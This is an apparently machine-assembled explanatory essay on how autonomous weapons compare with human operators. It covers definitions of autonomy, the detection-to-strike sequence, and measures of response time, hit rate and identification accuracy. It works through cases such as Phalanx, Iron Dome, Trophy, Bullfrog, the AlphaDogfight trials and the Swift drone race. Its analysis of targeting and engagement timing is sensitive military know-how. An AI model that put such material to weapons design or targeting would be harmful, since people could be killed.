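# Speed, accuracy and motive: autonomous weapons compared with human operators

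## What is compared, and how speed and accuracy are measured

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Weapons with some of this ability predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours such weapons, traces the American ones back to "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that homed on the noise of German submarines from May 1943. In the 1980s the US Army introduced the Patriot air-defence system and the Navy introduced the Aegis system for ships. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for a human crew to handle. Cameras and image-recognition software have since given small, cheap drones similar functions.

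People who defend autonomous weapons often claim that machines react faster and aim better than soldiers, and that they kill without rage or cruelty. The claim about performance can be tested, one task at a time, wherever someone has given machines and people the same task and recorded the results. The claim about motive is harder to settle. It depends on how anger, fear and the planned pursuit of gain contribute to killing by human combatants, and on what follows if a weapon has none of these motives. It also raises the more speculative question of whether artificial agents would inherit such motives from us, acquire others, or have none. The two claims need to be assessed separately, because a weapon that feels no anger may still mistake a farmer for a combatant.

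### Which weapons count as autonomous

Most writers quote the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual object, or a specific group of objects, for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. A weapon that operators can override is still autonomous if it would go ahead without them. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new text drops the word "human", which came before "operator" in the 2012 version, but the change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

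A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot, and steer itself over the last stretch to the target (terminal guidance). The Department of Defense defines selection narrowly. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but a weapon sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous because the operator hasn't selected a target. CNAS distinguishes the two types by the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it.

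Not everyone accepts this line. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the American definition the most commonly cited, but they know of no universally accepted standard for when a machine is fully autonomous, and they describe autonomy as a spectrum. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the rival definitions into a "standard" and a "demanding" view. The standard view is the American one, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. It covers weapons that armies have had for decades, such as missiles that home on enemy radars, and even landmines, though the Pentagon excludes landmines from its directive in a separate clause. The demanding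 view requires something closer to a mind. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the Ministry of Defence could then say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. The ministry has since softened the wording.

Lundgren and Wood suspect that the British definition served that declaration. Their own definition starts from the standard view and adds two conditions. The first is "machine-based", because otherwise combat dogs and arguably soldiers would qualify. The second is "if properly functioning", so that the rules still cover a broken weapon. They also report that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, close to the American one, for systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They find even this too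 broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

A comparison with human operators needs the broad definition, because the demanding one would leave almost nothing to measure. The American wording may change soon. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy.

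### The steps from detection to strike

An attack is a chain of separate tasks, which soldiers call the "detect-to-engage sequence" or "kill chain". For example, a ship may use a rapid-fire gun as its last defence against a missile approaching low over the water.

The ship must first *detect* the missile by telling its radar echo from the clutter of the waves. It *tracks* the missile by joining successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading, and *identifies* it by class, such as hostile missile, friendly helicopter or airliner. Then a person or a machine must *decide* to fire. With a gun, to *steer* means to point the barrel where the missile will be when the shells arrive. If the shells average 1,000 metres per second and the missile flies at 300, shells fired when it is 1,500 metres away will meet it a little over a second later, after it has come about 350 metres closer. The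 shells *hit* or miss, and the ship must then *assess* the result and fire again if the missile is still flying.

The same gun can work under four arrangements.

| Step | Manual control | In the loop | On the loop | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Lookout or radar operator | Radar and computer | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Track | Crew plot the path | Computer | Computer | Computer |
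| Identify | Crew | Computer proposes a class, a person checks it | Computer, with a person watching | Computer |
| Decide | Officer orders fire | A person must approve each engagement | Computer opens fire unless a person stops it | Computer opens fire |
| Steer | Gunner aims | Computer aims | Computer aims | Computer aims |
| Hit | Gunner fires | Gun fires after approval | Gun fires | Gun fires |
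| Assess | Crew | Computer and crew | Computer, with a person watching | Computer |

Full autonomy is also called "out of the loop". An officer still decides when and where to switch the gun on, but nobody supervises individual engagements. In practice, the two middle arrangements differ when the operator is too distracted or too slow to act. With a human in the loop, the gun doesn't fire, but with a human on the loop, it does. The Pentagon calls a gun semi-autonomous if a human must approve each target, but already autonomous if its human supervisor can only stop it.

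Officials use these phrases loosely. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a CSIS analysis from before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense requires room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is much vaguer. "Human in the loop" did appear in a revision of American targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg's reporters read the unpublished text. According to their account, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and future systems as ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". But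 initiating an action is a weaker condition than approving each engagement. An officer who switches on an automatic gun in the morning has, in a sense, initiated whatever it shoots at in the afternoon. From here on, "in the loop" has the strict meaning given in the table.

General statements about "autonomous weapons" can also mislead because a weapon may automate only one step in the sequence. For example, a pilot may pick out a truck and let software steer the drone over the last few hundred metres. If that drone hits more often than one under manual control, this is evidence about the software's steering, but not about whether it could have found the truck or told it from an ambulance.

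### Measures of speed

*Response time* runs from the moment a threat or target can be detected to the weapon's action. If the missile in the example comes within view of the radar at 15 kilometres and flies at 300 metres per second, the ship has 50 seconds before impact. If the gun is effective only over the last 1,500 metres, all the earlier steps must be complete by the time five seconds remain.

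Measured response time depends heavily on when the clock starts. A test that starts it when the radar reports the missile leaves out any time when the missile was in plain view but the radar failed to pick it out, so whichever side is slow to notice looks faster than it is. A test that starts it when a light comes on in front of a waiting volunteer measures reflexes, and leaves out the search, the doubt and the call to a superior that take up most of the time in a real engagement. Averages also leave out threats that the operator or the machine never noticed, because those have no response time. A system could improve its average by missing all the difficult cases, so response times mean little unless the number of misses is reported with them.

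### Two properties called accuracy

*Hit rate* is the share of attempts that strike the intended target, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. For example, a unit might launch 100 drones. Jamming or bad weather brings down 20 on the way, another 20 arrive but never find the target, and 48 of the 60 that make a final dive hit it. The hit rate is then 48 per cent of launches, 60 per cent of arrivals or 80 per cent of dives. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the last figure and a sceptical officer the first. A hit rate is therefore useful only when its author states what counted as an attempt.

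For bombs and shells, engineers often give a distance instead. The *circular error probable* is the radius of a circle around the intended target within which half of all shots fall. CNAS gives 3,300 feet, or about a kilometre, for American bombs over Germany in the Second World War, against average misses of tens of feet or less for modern guided weapons. If misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped way, equally in all directions, the chance that one shot lands within a distance $r$ of the target is

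$$P = 1 - 2^{-(r/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

With the wartime figure, about one bomb in 1,600 would fall within 100 feet of its target, which helps to explain why commanders sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time. With a circular error probable of 50 feet, about 94 per cent of bombs would fall within that distance. Much of the improvement that people credit to "smart" weapons is an improvement in steering alone.

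*Identification accuracy*, a separate property, is how often a person or a machine puts an object in the right class, such as tank, truck, soldier or civilian. A *false positive* is a non-target that the observer marks as a target, and a *false negative* is a real target that the observer misses. Most systems have a threshold that trades one error for the other. At a low threshold, the software marks nearly every tank but also many tractors. Raising the threshold reduces these false positives but causes the software to miss more tanks. Human observers also become more or less willing to mark targets depending on their orders and how nervous they are. A comparison of only one type of error may therefore show only that one side was more willing to mark objects as targets.

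A commander with a list of marked objects wants to know something else again, namely what share of them really are targets. This is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on how common targets are in the scene. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and 20 of them are tanks. The software marks 90 per cent of the tanks and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other vehicles. That makes 18 real tanks and 49 cars, buses and tractors. The software has classed almost 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly, yet only 27 per cent of those it marked are tanks. On a battlefield where half of the 1,000 vehicles are tanks, the same software with the same error rates would be right about 95 per cent of the objects it marked. In general, if $p$ is the share of real targets among all objects, $s$ the share of targets that the system marks and $f$ the share of non-targets that it marks,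 then

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

On the road with 20 tanks, a program that never marked any vehicle as a tank would still classify 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly. An accuracy figure is therefore nearly useless without the mix of objects it was measured on.

A weapon can hit the target it was aimed at even when that target was wrongly identified. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, because the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking warplane. A table of hit rates would count this as a success, since the ship hit the aircraft it aimed at. The failure was a false positive, which a more precise missile would not have prevented. CNAS blames the cognitive overload of commanders dealing with gunboats and aircraft at once, and suggests that better automatic data processing might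 have prevented the disaster. That may be right, but it is conjecture, and the *Vincennes* already carried the automated Aegis combat system.

Misidentification is common enough to matter more than poor aim. In an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that CNAS cites, it caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible, and human operators made most of the misidentifications. These figures are a strong reason to want better identification, but they don't give an error rate for people or machines because they leave out how many identifications each made.

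### Which human?

Human operators also differ too much to serve as a single standard. A rifleman sees the target directly and can fire within moments, but he has to aim by hand, often in bad light and under fire, so he can misidentify the target or miss it. The pilot of a large drone may sit on another continent. If the link runs through a satellite in geostationary orbit, the speed of light alone makes the picture about a quarter of a second old on arrival and delays the command by the same amount. In that half second, a car at 54 kilometres an hour moves seven and a half metres. A radar crew works from symbols and speeds on a screen, without seeing the object, and its members must talk to one another before anyone acts. Their characteristic mistake is to misidentify the object, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. An imagery analyst, who does not fire the weapon, may have minutes or hours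 to study one picture and can ask a colleague. The analyst's mistakes are false positives and false negatives.

Conditions also change how each of these people performs. Hepworth and colleagues list terrain, weather, injury, impaired senses and depleted mental resources among the things that alter behaviour in war, along with physical breakdown in both humans and robots. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opens with his own Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. A laboratory test with rested volunteers is a poor guide to how men in that state would identify a target, and a classifier's score on clear daytime photographs is a poor guide to its performance in smoke.

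## Response time against missiles, shells and rockets

Armed forces automated defence before attack because an incoming missile leaves so little time to respond. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that weapons able to select and attack targets on their own were mostly defensive, and that their owners meant them to fire without human approval only when a person would be too slow. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries owned such systems.

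At sea, the threat was the anti-ship missile, which was small, fast and low-flying. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, warships had no defence against it when it appeared, although even small countries could field it. The US Navy tried both missiles and guns as defences. In January 1973 it put two Army 20-millimetre guns on the destroyer USS *Coontz*. A gunner aimed one through a sight while a shipmate gave him ranges by telephone, and a radar fire-control system aimed the other. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* does not report how the two methods compared, only that the Navy eventually judged the guns ineffective and replaced them with missile launchers. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that needs no gunner, entered service in 1980.

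### The human delay

A person responding to a threat has to see it, recognise it, choose what to do and act. Psychologists measure seeing and acting together as *simple reaction time*. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65 press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the screen and mouse. Woods and colleagues estimated that seeing the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds. Other large studies report averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and some of that spread probably comes from slow computers.

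People take longer to respond when they must recognise something and choose between responses. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 1,466 people from the same population pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average. Subtracting their simple reaction time leaves 319 milliseconds for telling the letters apart and choosing the button. They pressed the wrong button 6.5 per cent of the time. They took about 575 milliseconds when a letter shared only its colour or shape with the blue P, and 527 when it shared neither.

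More options usually mean more delay. Hick's law, also called the Hick–Hyman law, states that the average time to choose among $N$ equally likely options grows with the logarithm of their number:

$$T = a + b \log_2 N$$

Here $a$ is the time for a response that involves no choice and $b$ is the time added by each doubling of the options. Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Berton (2013), in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, measured both with a panel of lights and buttons. Ten young adults began to move after 308, 384, 493, 569 and 600 milliseconds when there were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 possible responses, or about 77 milliseconds more per doubling. For fourteen people with an average age of 78, each doubling added about 135 milliseconds. The task was deliberately awkward, since the volunteers had to reach for the button opposite the one that lit up. When another group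 reached for the lit button itself, each doubling added 31 milliseconds.

Practice may remove even the small delay that comes from having more options. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people chose as quickly among many options as among few, and *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the effect becomes undetectable in over-learned tasks. Hick's law is therefore a weak argument for automating the work of a well-trained crew. Even for the untrained volunteers, going from one option to 16 added only about 0.3 seconds.

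Clutter slows people more than the number of buttons does. In *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search*, young adults looked for objects in virtual scenes. After first looking at the right object, they took 0.84 seconds to select it in moderately cluttered scenes and 0.97 seconds in highly cluttered ones. These times exclude the search itself.

### The machine delay

A radar-guided gun also has delays. The first comes from the sensor update. A radar whose antenna turns once a second measures the target's position once a second, and a missile at 300 metres per second travels 300 metres between measurements. The second comes from tracking. A single echo may give a position, but the software needs more to establish a path and to reject chance echoes from waves or birds. Waiting for three echoes, one second apart, takes two seconds. Computing the aiming point adds very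 little delay on any modern processor.

*Mechanical aiming* takes longer. NavWeaps gives the current Phalanx a top turning rate of about 115 degrees per second and an acceleration of 8 radians per second squared. At those rates, a quarter turn that starts and ends at rest takes about one second. The barrels of early versions needed up to another half second to reach full speed. A gun with all these delays would need about three and a half seconds from the first echo to full fire. One type of shell used in the Army's version of Phalanx then takes 3.69 seconds to cover 2,000 metres, during which a missile travelling at 300 metres per second comes 1.1 kilometres closer.

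So a machine's total response time can be much longer than a human reflex. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, a British air-defence missile. That is more than ten times as long as the New Zealanders needed to choose between two buttons, but the six seconds cover most of an engagement sequence, of which a button press is only a tiny part.

### The time available

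Whether either delay matters depends on how long the threat takes to arrive:

$$\text{time available} = \frac{\text{detection distance} - \text{minimum intercept distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

The minimum intercept distance is the closest a missile can get to the ship before stopping it no longer helps, because the fragments would still hit the ship. The examples below leave out this distance, so they slightly overstate the time the defender has.

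A missile detected 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second and in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. A better radar adds little warning time against a low-flying missile, because the Earth's curvature hides the missile until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water has no line of sight to a missile flying 3 metres above the water until the missile is about 26 kilometres away. On land the distances can be far shorter. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds.

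| Threat | Time available | Share used by a two-way choice (0.55 s) | Share used by a 10-second confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 25 km, 300 m/s | 83 s | 0.7% | 12% |
| Missile at 25 km, 1,000 m/s | 25 s | 2% | 40% |
| Missile at 9.1 km, 1,000 m/s | 9.1 s | 6% | 110% |
| Grenade at 100 m, 250 m/s | 0.4 s | 138% | 2,500% |

Human reaction speed hardly matters against missiles, because operators spend most of the time on confirmation: looking again, asking a colleague or waiting for an order. Human reflexes are too slow only against the grenade. If an average volunteer did nothing but press a button at the first flash, the grenade would be about 40 metres away by the time they pressed it, leaving no time to decide whether it was a grenade.

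Delay also reduces the number of times a ship can attempt an interception. Suppose that each attempt takes eight seconds, including a check of the result, and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. In 25 seconds the ship can make three attempts. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97 per cent. If an operator first takes 10 seconds to confirm, the remaining 15 seconds allow only one attempt, and the chance falls to 70 per cent. The ship's chance of being hit therefore rises from about 3 per cent to 30 per cent, even though its gun is just as accurate.

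The attack that killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in May 1987 shows how human operators can lose the time they have to respond. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* reconstructs it minute by minute. At 21:07 an officer noticed an Iraqi jet change course towards the ship, and the crew called the captain but could not find him. At 21:08, as the pilot was firing his second missile, they radioed to ask who he was and put their Phalanx on standby. At 21:09 a lookout reported an incoming missile to the operations room, but nobody there passed the report to the officer who needed it. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said that only seconds remained once the lookout saw the missile, and that the crew was still switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic.

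The case does not clearly show that the machine would have saved them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, anonymous officials said that the gun was not in full working order and should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. The House Armed Services Committee, quoted by Time, concluded that the crew could have made a hit less likely but could not have ruled one out. But the delays on the *Stark* were much longer than human reaction time, and an automatic gun that a person must first switch on is subject to all of them.

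### How the automatic modes work

On a ship with Phalanx, the crew make their decisions before the missile appears. They choose the mode and can adjust the range of speeds that the system will treat as a threat. In automatic mode, the search radar then looks for objects, and the software treats an object as a target if it is getting closer, will hit the ship if it continues on its predicted path, and has a speed within the limits. According to NavWeaps, a version from 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at 3,600. The gun's listed effective range is only 1,490 metres, so the earliest shells probably have little chance of hitting.

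A second radar tracks the chosen target while the mount turns, and the gun fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Once the system assesses the target as destroyed, it stops firing and moves to the next. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet, Phalanx performs every step from search to kill assessment autonomously. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire, which limits how many missiles one gun can stop. Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun with a larger calibre, works on the same principle.

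NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-engineering command, describes such guns as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". That fairly describes the whole sequence, but there is little public evidence of how reliably the guns intercept their targets. In 1975 the Navy mounted a prototype on an empty hulk and fired several kinds of missile at it, and NavWeaps reports that the gun destroyed all of them before they reached the ship. Without a stated number of missiles or a human-operated gun for comparison, the trial doesn't give a reliable hit rate or show whether the gun outperforms human operators. Interception also depends on the gun being in working order, and a Navy readiness database put its availability at only 72 to 81 per cent in the fiscal years 1997 to 1999.

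Iron Dome, the Israeli system that launches missiles at rockets, estimates where each rocket will land and uses this to calculate whether to launch an interceptor, a step that a ship's gun doesn't need. Rockets heading for open ground can be left alone. Commanders choose beforehand whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen expect the choice to depend on the nature of the threat and how close it is, but they found too little public information to compare different armies' rules.

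Iron Dome's interception rate depends on whether it includes the rockets that the software ignores because of where it estimates they will land. Suppose that militants fire 100 rockets, the software ignores 60 and the battery destroys 34 of the other 40. The rate is 85 per cent of the rockets engaged and 34 per cent of those fired. The first figure is the better measure of the interceptors, provided that the software was right about the 60. If two of those fell on houses, the system failed to stop them, but the 85 per cent figure does not include those failures.

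Vehicle protection systems such as the Israeli Trophy fire without human approval because an engagement may be over in less than half a second. Sensors around a tank detect an approaching grenade or missile, software assesses the threat from its speed and path, and the system fires a counter-charge to destroy it or reduce its impact. Trophy also calculates the shooter's location. The crew can switch the system off or override it, but they have no time to take part in an engagement. All 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen found carry out every step from detection to firing automatically.

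Systems that intercept anti-tank missiles vary enormously in reaction time. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who take the figures from an American congressional report, write that a system with a 300-millisecond reaction time could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it came from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one from 10 metres. A missile at 300 metres per second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the reaction time can't account for all of the 400 metres. The missile presumably covers the rest while the system detects and tracks it, steps that the quoted reaction time leaves out. The same report gives the German Active Defense System a reaction time below one millisecond.

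Most of the combat evidence for Trophy comes from Israel's armed forces, which use it. They reported far fewer armoured vehicle losses in Gaza in 2014, when their Merkava tanks carried Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006. The drop is consistent with Trophy working, but the two wars also differed in terrain, tactics and opponents, so it can't be converted into an interception rate.

### Gun turrets against drones

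Armies are now buying the same kind of automation to shoot down drones, which are much slower. In July 2026 the Texas company Allen Control Systems announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog turret for a light air-defence system carried on a pair of all-terrain vehicles. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the turret aims an ordinary 7.62-millimetre machine gun, which fires 850 rounds a minute. According to C4ISRNET, it detects and tracks drones and points the gun automatically. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* counts Bullfrog among autonomous weapons already in the field, but automatic aiming alone wouldn't make it autonomous. Under the Pentagon's definition, it is semi-autonomous if a marine must approve each target.

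Against a single drone, the turret's reaction speed matters less than its aim. A drone flying at 40 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cross the gun's claimed effective range of 800 metres, which gives a person ample time to see it and open fire. Hitting it is much harder. If bullets average 600 metres per second, they take 1.3 seconds to travel 800 metres, and a drone crossing the line of fire moves more than 50 metres in that time. The turret, like a gunner, has to predict where the drone will be, and it may well do that better. Time is shorter when drones come in groups. If five arrive together, there are only four seconds to deal with each.

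The performance figures come from the maker. UNITED24 Media's *US Marines Roll Out 10 AI Gun Turrets to Stop Shaheds* repeats the 800-metre range and an estimated cost of about $10 per drone. At an illustrative price of a dollar a cartridge, $10 would buy ten rounds, or 0.7 seconds of fire, so the estimate assumes very good shooting. The company also claims, in a release carried by Unmanned Airspace, that the US Army and Navy already use Bullfrog and that a joint task force has validated it. Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, mentions an operational assessment for the Army, and Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* describes a $1.5 million contract to try the turret on armoured vehicles. The Marines' purchase shows that they expect the turret to work, but no independent hit rate appears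 to be public.

### Where the task stops suiting machines

Missile defence suits machines because it requires little object recognition. Phalanx's three tests concern only an object's motion. Over open water that is usually enough, because there are few types of object to tell apart, civilian traffic is sparse, and hardly anything except a missile flies straight at a warship at several hundred metres per second. Rockets and grenades are nearly as distinctive. The positive predictive value is therefore high even though the tests are crude.

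The tests fail when something harmless moves like a threat. National Security Journal reports that a Phalanx once locked onto a friendly American jet and opened fire. Larger air-defence systems reduce this risk by using the flight paths of known aircraft and radio equipment that requests identification, but close-range guns seldom have such equipment. The equipment can identify only friendly aircraft, so an airliner that gives no valid reply remains an unknown. The Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns involved far more elaborate systems than these guns, with crews at the consoles.

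Threats can also fail the tests. A drone may be too slow for the lower speed limit, and if the crew reduce the limit to catch it, helicopters and light aircraft may qualify too. Small boats are even harder to identify, since a fishing boat and an attacker can approach at the same speed. Phalanx fires under manual control against surface targets, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing. A newer version gives the operator an infrared camera to find the boats and limits the gun to 50-round bursts, with pauses to see the result. The Navy therefore kept a person in control of firing where motion alone doesn't identify the enemy, while an automatic tracker aims the gun.

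On land, many vehicle protection systems use explosive charges that can endanger people nearby. Boulanin and Verbruggen list this danger to civilians and friendly troops among the reasons why the United States, a pioneer of the technology, had still not fielded one by 2017. They also found that automatic target recognition rapidly gets worse as scenes become more cluttered and the weather deteriorates. Anti-drone turrets have to work in these conditions. Where both armies fly similar quadcopters, a turret can't tell whose drone it is from its speed and path, so the crew must approve each target, keep their own drones out of the turret's range or accept that it will shoot some of them down.

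## Flying against human pilots

A pilot has to correct an aircraft's path continuously, so reacting quickly should help more in flying than in most of the engagement sequence. Flying is also one of the few military skills in which software has competed directly against human experts, in dogfights and in races between small drones.

### The simulated dogfights of 2020

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ended a year-long competition among eight teams by matching the winning program against a fighter pilot. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation, which was built by the authors' laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Both sides flew a simulated F-16 in five one-on-one gun fights from neutral starting positions. The pilot, whose call sign was Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and wore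 a virtual-reality headset. Heron Systems' program won 5–0. If the two sides were evenly matched, the program would have only a 3 per cent chance of winning all five fights, so luck is a poor explanation. Lockheed Martin's program, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021).

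The rules suited software, though. The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose. The damage per second grew as the distance $d$, in feet, shrank:

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

Lockheed's program could adjust the controls 50 times a second. The simulator supplied the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without the noise of a real sensor. Heron's program won most of its fights with accurate shots at the *merge*, when the two aircraft first meet. If each flies at 200 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks from 3,000 to 500 feet in less than two seconds. At the far end of that zone, the cone is only about 32 metres wide. A pilot who takes a fifth of a second to react loses a tenth of the pass before he can correct his aim. Banger survived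 the early passes only in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred sharply out of the other aircraft's plane of motion, but he still lost.

His headset displayed information intended to match what the program received, such as the distance to the enemy and the closing speed, but he had to read it while flying, whereas the program received it as numbers. DeMay and colleagues count "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the trials. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) points out that no one had yet trained the programs to follow safety guidelines. A head-on attack is less attractive to a pilot in a real aircraft, who may die in a collision. DARPA officials said during the broadcast that pilots were a long way from handing over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*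 (2020).

### How engineers train software to fly

Lockheed used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to collect more of it. The result is a *policy*, a function that turns the current situation into a command. An untrained program inflicts so little damage on the enemy that it might never learn anything if damage were the only reward, so Pope and colleagues also rewarded intermediate achievements, such as a good position behind the opponent. They trained one policy to gain position, a second to shoot cautiously and a third to shoot aggressively. They then trained a fourth to choose which of the three to use, ten times a second.

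Flying a real aircraft is harder than flying a simulated one because the control software isn't given the aircraft's exact position, and the aircraft never behaves quite like the simulation. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, overcame both problems well enough to beat champions at first-person-view (FPV) racing in 2022. In this sport, pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while watching video from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) explains how Swift did it.

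Swift has a perception system and a control policy. The perception system estimates the drone's motion from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors in this estimate accumulate, so a neural network also finds the corners of the gates in each image and compares them with a map of the track. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses this comparison to correct the accumulated error. The control policy turns the drone's estimated state and the position of the next gate into thrust and rotation commands.

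In training, the policy received this reward at each step:

$$r = r_{\text{progress}} + r_{\text{view}} + r_{\text{smooth}} - r_{\text{crash}}$$

The first term of the reward is proportional to the distance the drone gains towards the next gate. The second rewards keeping that gate in the camera's view, which improves the position estimate, and the third rewards smooth commands. The last is a fixed penalty for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying in parallel.

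A policy trained this way can still fail on a real drone. When Kaufmann and colleagues added realistic errors to a simulator, none of three rival methods, including an uncorrected policy, could complete a lap. For Swift, they flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true path. They used the recording to model the errors in the drone's position estimates and the difference between its real and simulated accelerations. They then added both to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift raced without the external cameras, but its training was tailored to this track, where its human opponents had a week to practise.

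### Swift against three champions

Each race was three laps of 75 metres through seven gates, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It won 15 of the 25 races overall, but an evenly matched drone would win at least that many about one time in five. The evidence that Swift was faster is stronger. It recorded the best race time by half a second, and over several hundred laps its times were lower on average and varied less, although the pilots didn't push for speed on every lap.

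Kaufmann and colleagues give Swift a delay of 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting. They give expert pilots an average of 220 milliseconds, close to the simple reaction time of an untrained volunteer. At 20 metres per second, the distances flown before a correction are

$$20 \times 0.04 = 0.8 \text{ m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 20 \times 0.22 = 4.4 \text{ m}$$

The extra 3.6 metres matter little at a gate that the pilot has practised for a week, because he can begin the turn early. They matter more when something unexpected pushes the drone off course. A racing gate may be only 1.5 metres wide, and a drone carried sideways at 2 metres per second by another drone's wake drifts 8 centimetres in 40 milliseconds and 44 centimetres in 220 milliseconds.

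Reflexes explain only part of Swift's speed. It took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, which would account for about a quarter of its half-second lead. It also flew tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimised the path over a longer stretch of track, whereas pilots plan at most one gate ahead. If so, the tighter turns came from better planning, which a pilot wouldn't automatically gain by reacting faster.

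The two sides also had different information. Swift had an inertial sensor, while the pilots sat on the ground and couldn't feel their drones accelerate. But Swift's camera took only 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. At 20 metres per second, Swift flew 67 centimetres between images and the pilots' drones flew 17. Neither side had the exact information that the programs had in the 2020 dogfights.

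A pilot may lose consciousness under high acceleration, which is a good reason to expect a fighter without a cockpit to turn harder and perform better. Neither the simulated dogfights nor the drone races tested this, because no aircraft carried a pilot and the opposing aircraft had similar physical limits. High acceleration can also affect electronics. The drone that beat the pilots in Abu Dhabi in 2025 had an accelerometer that overloaded at 16 times the force of gravity. The resulting errors caused several crashes until its engineers replaced the bad readings with predictions from a model of the drone.

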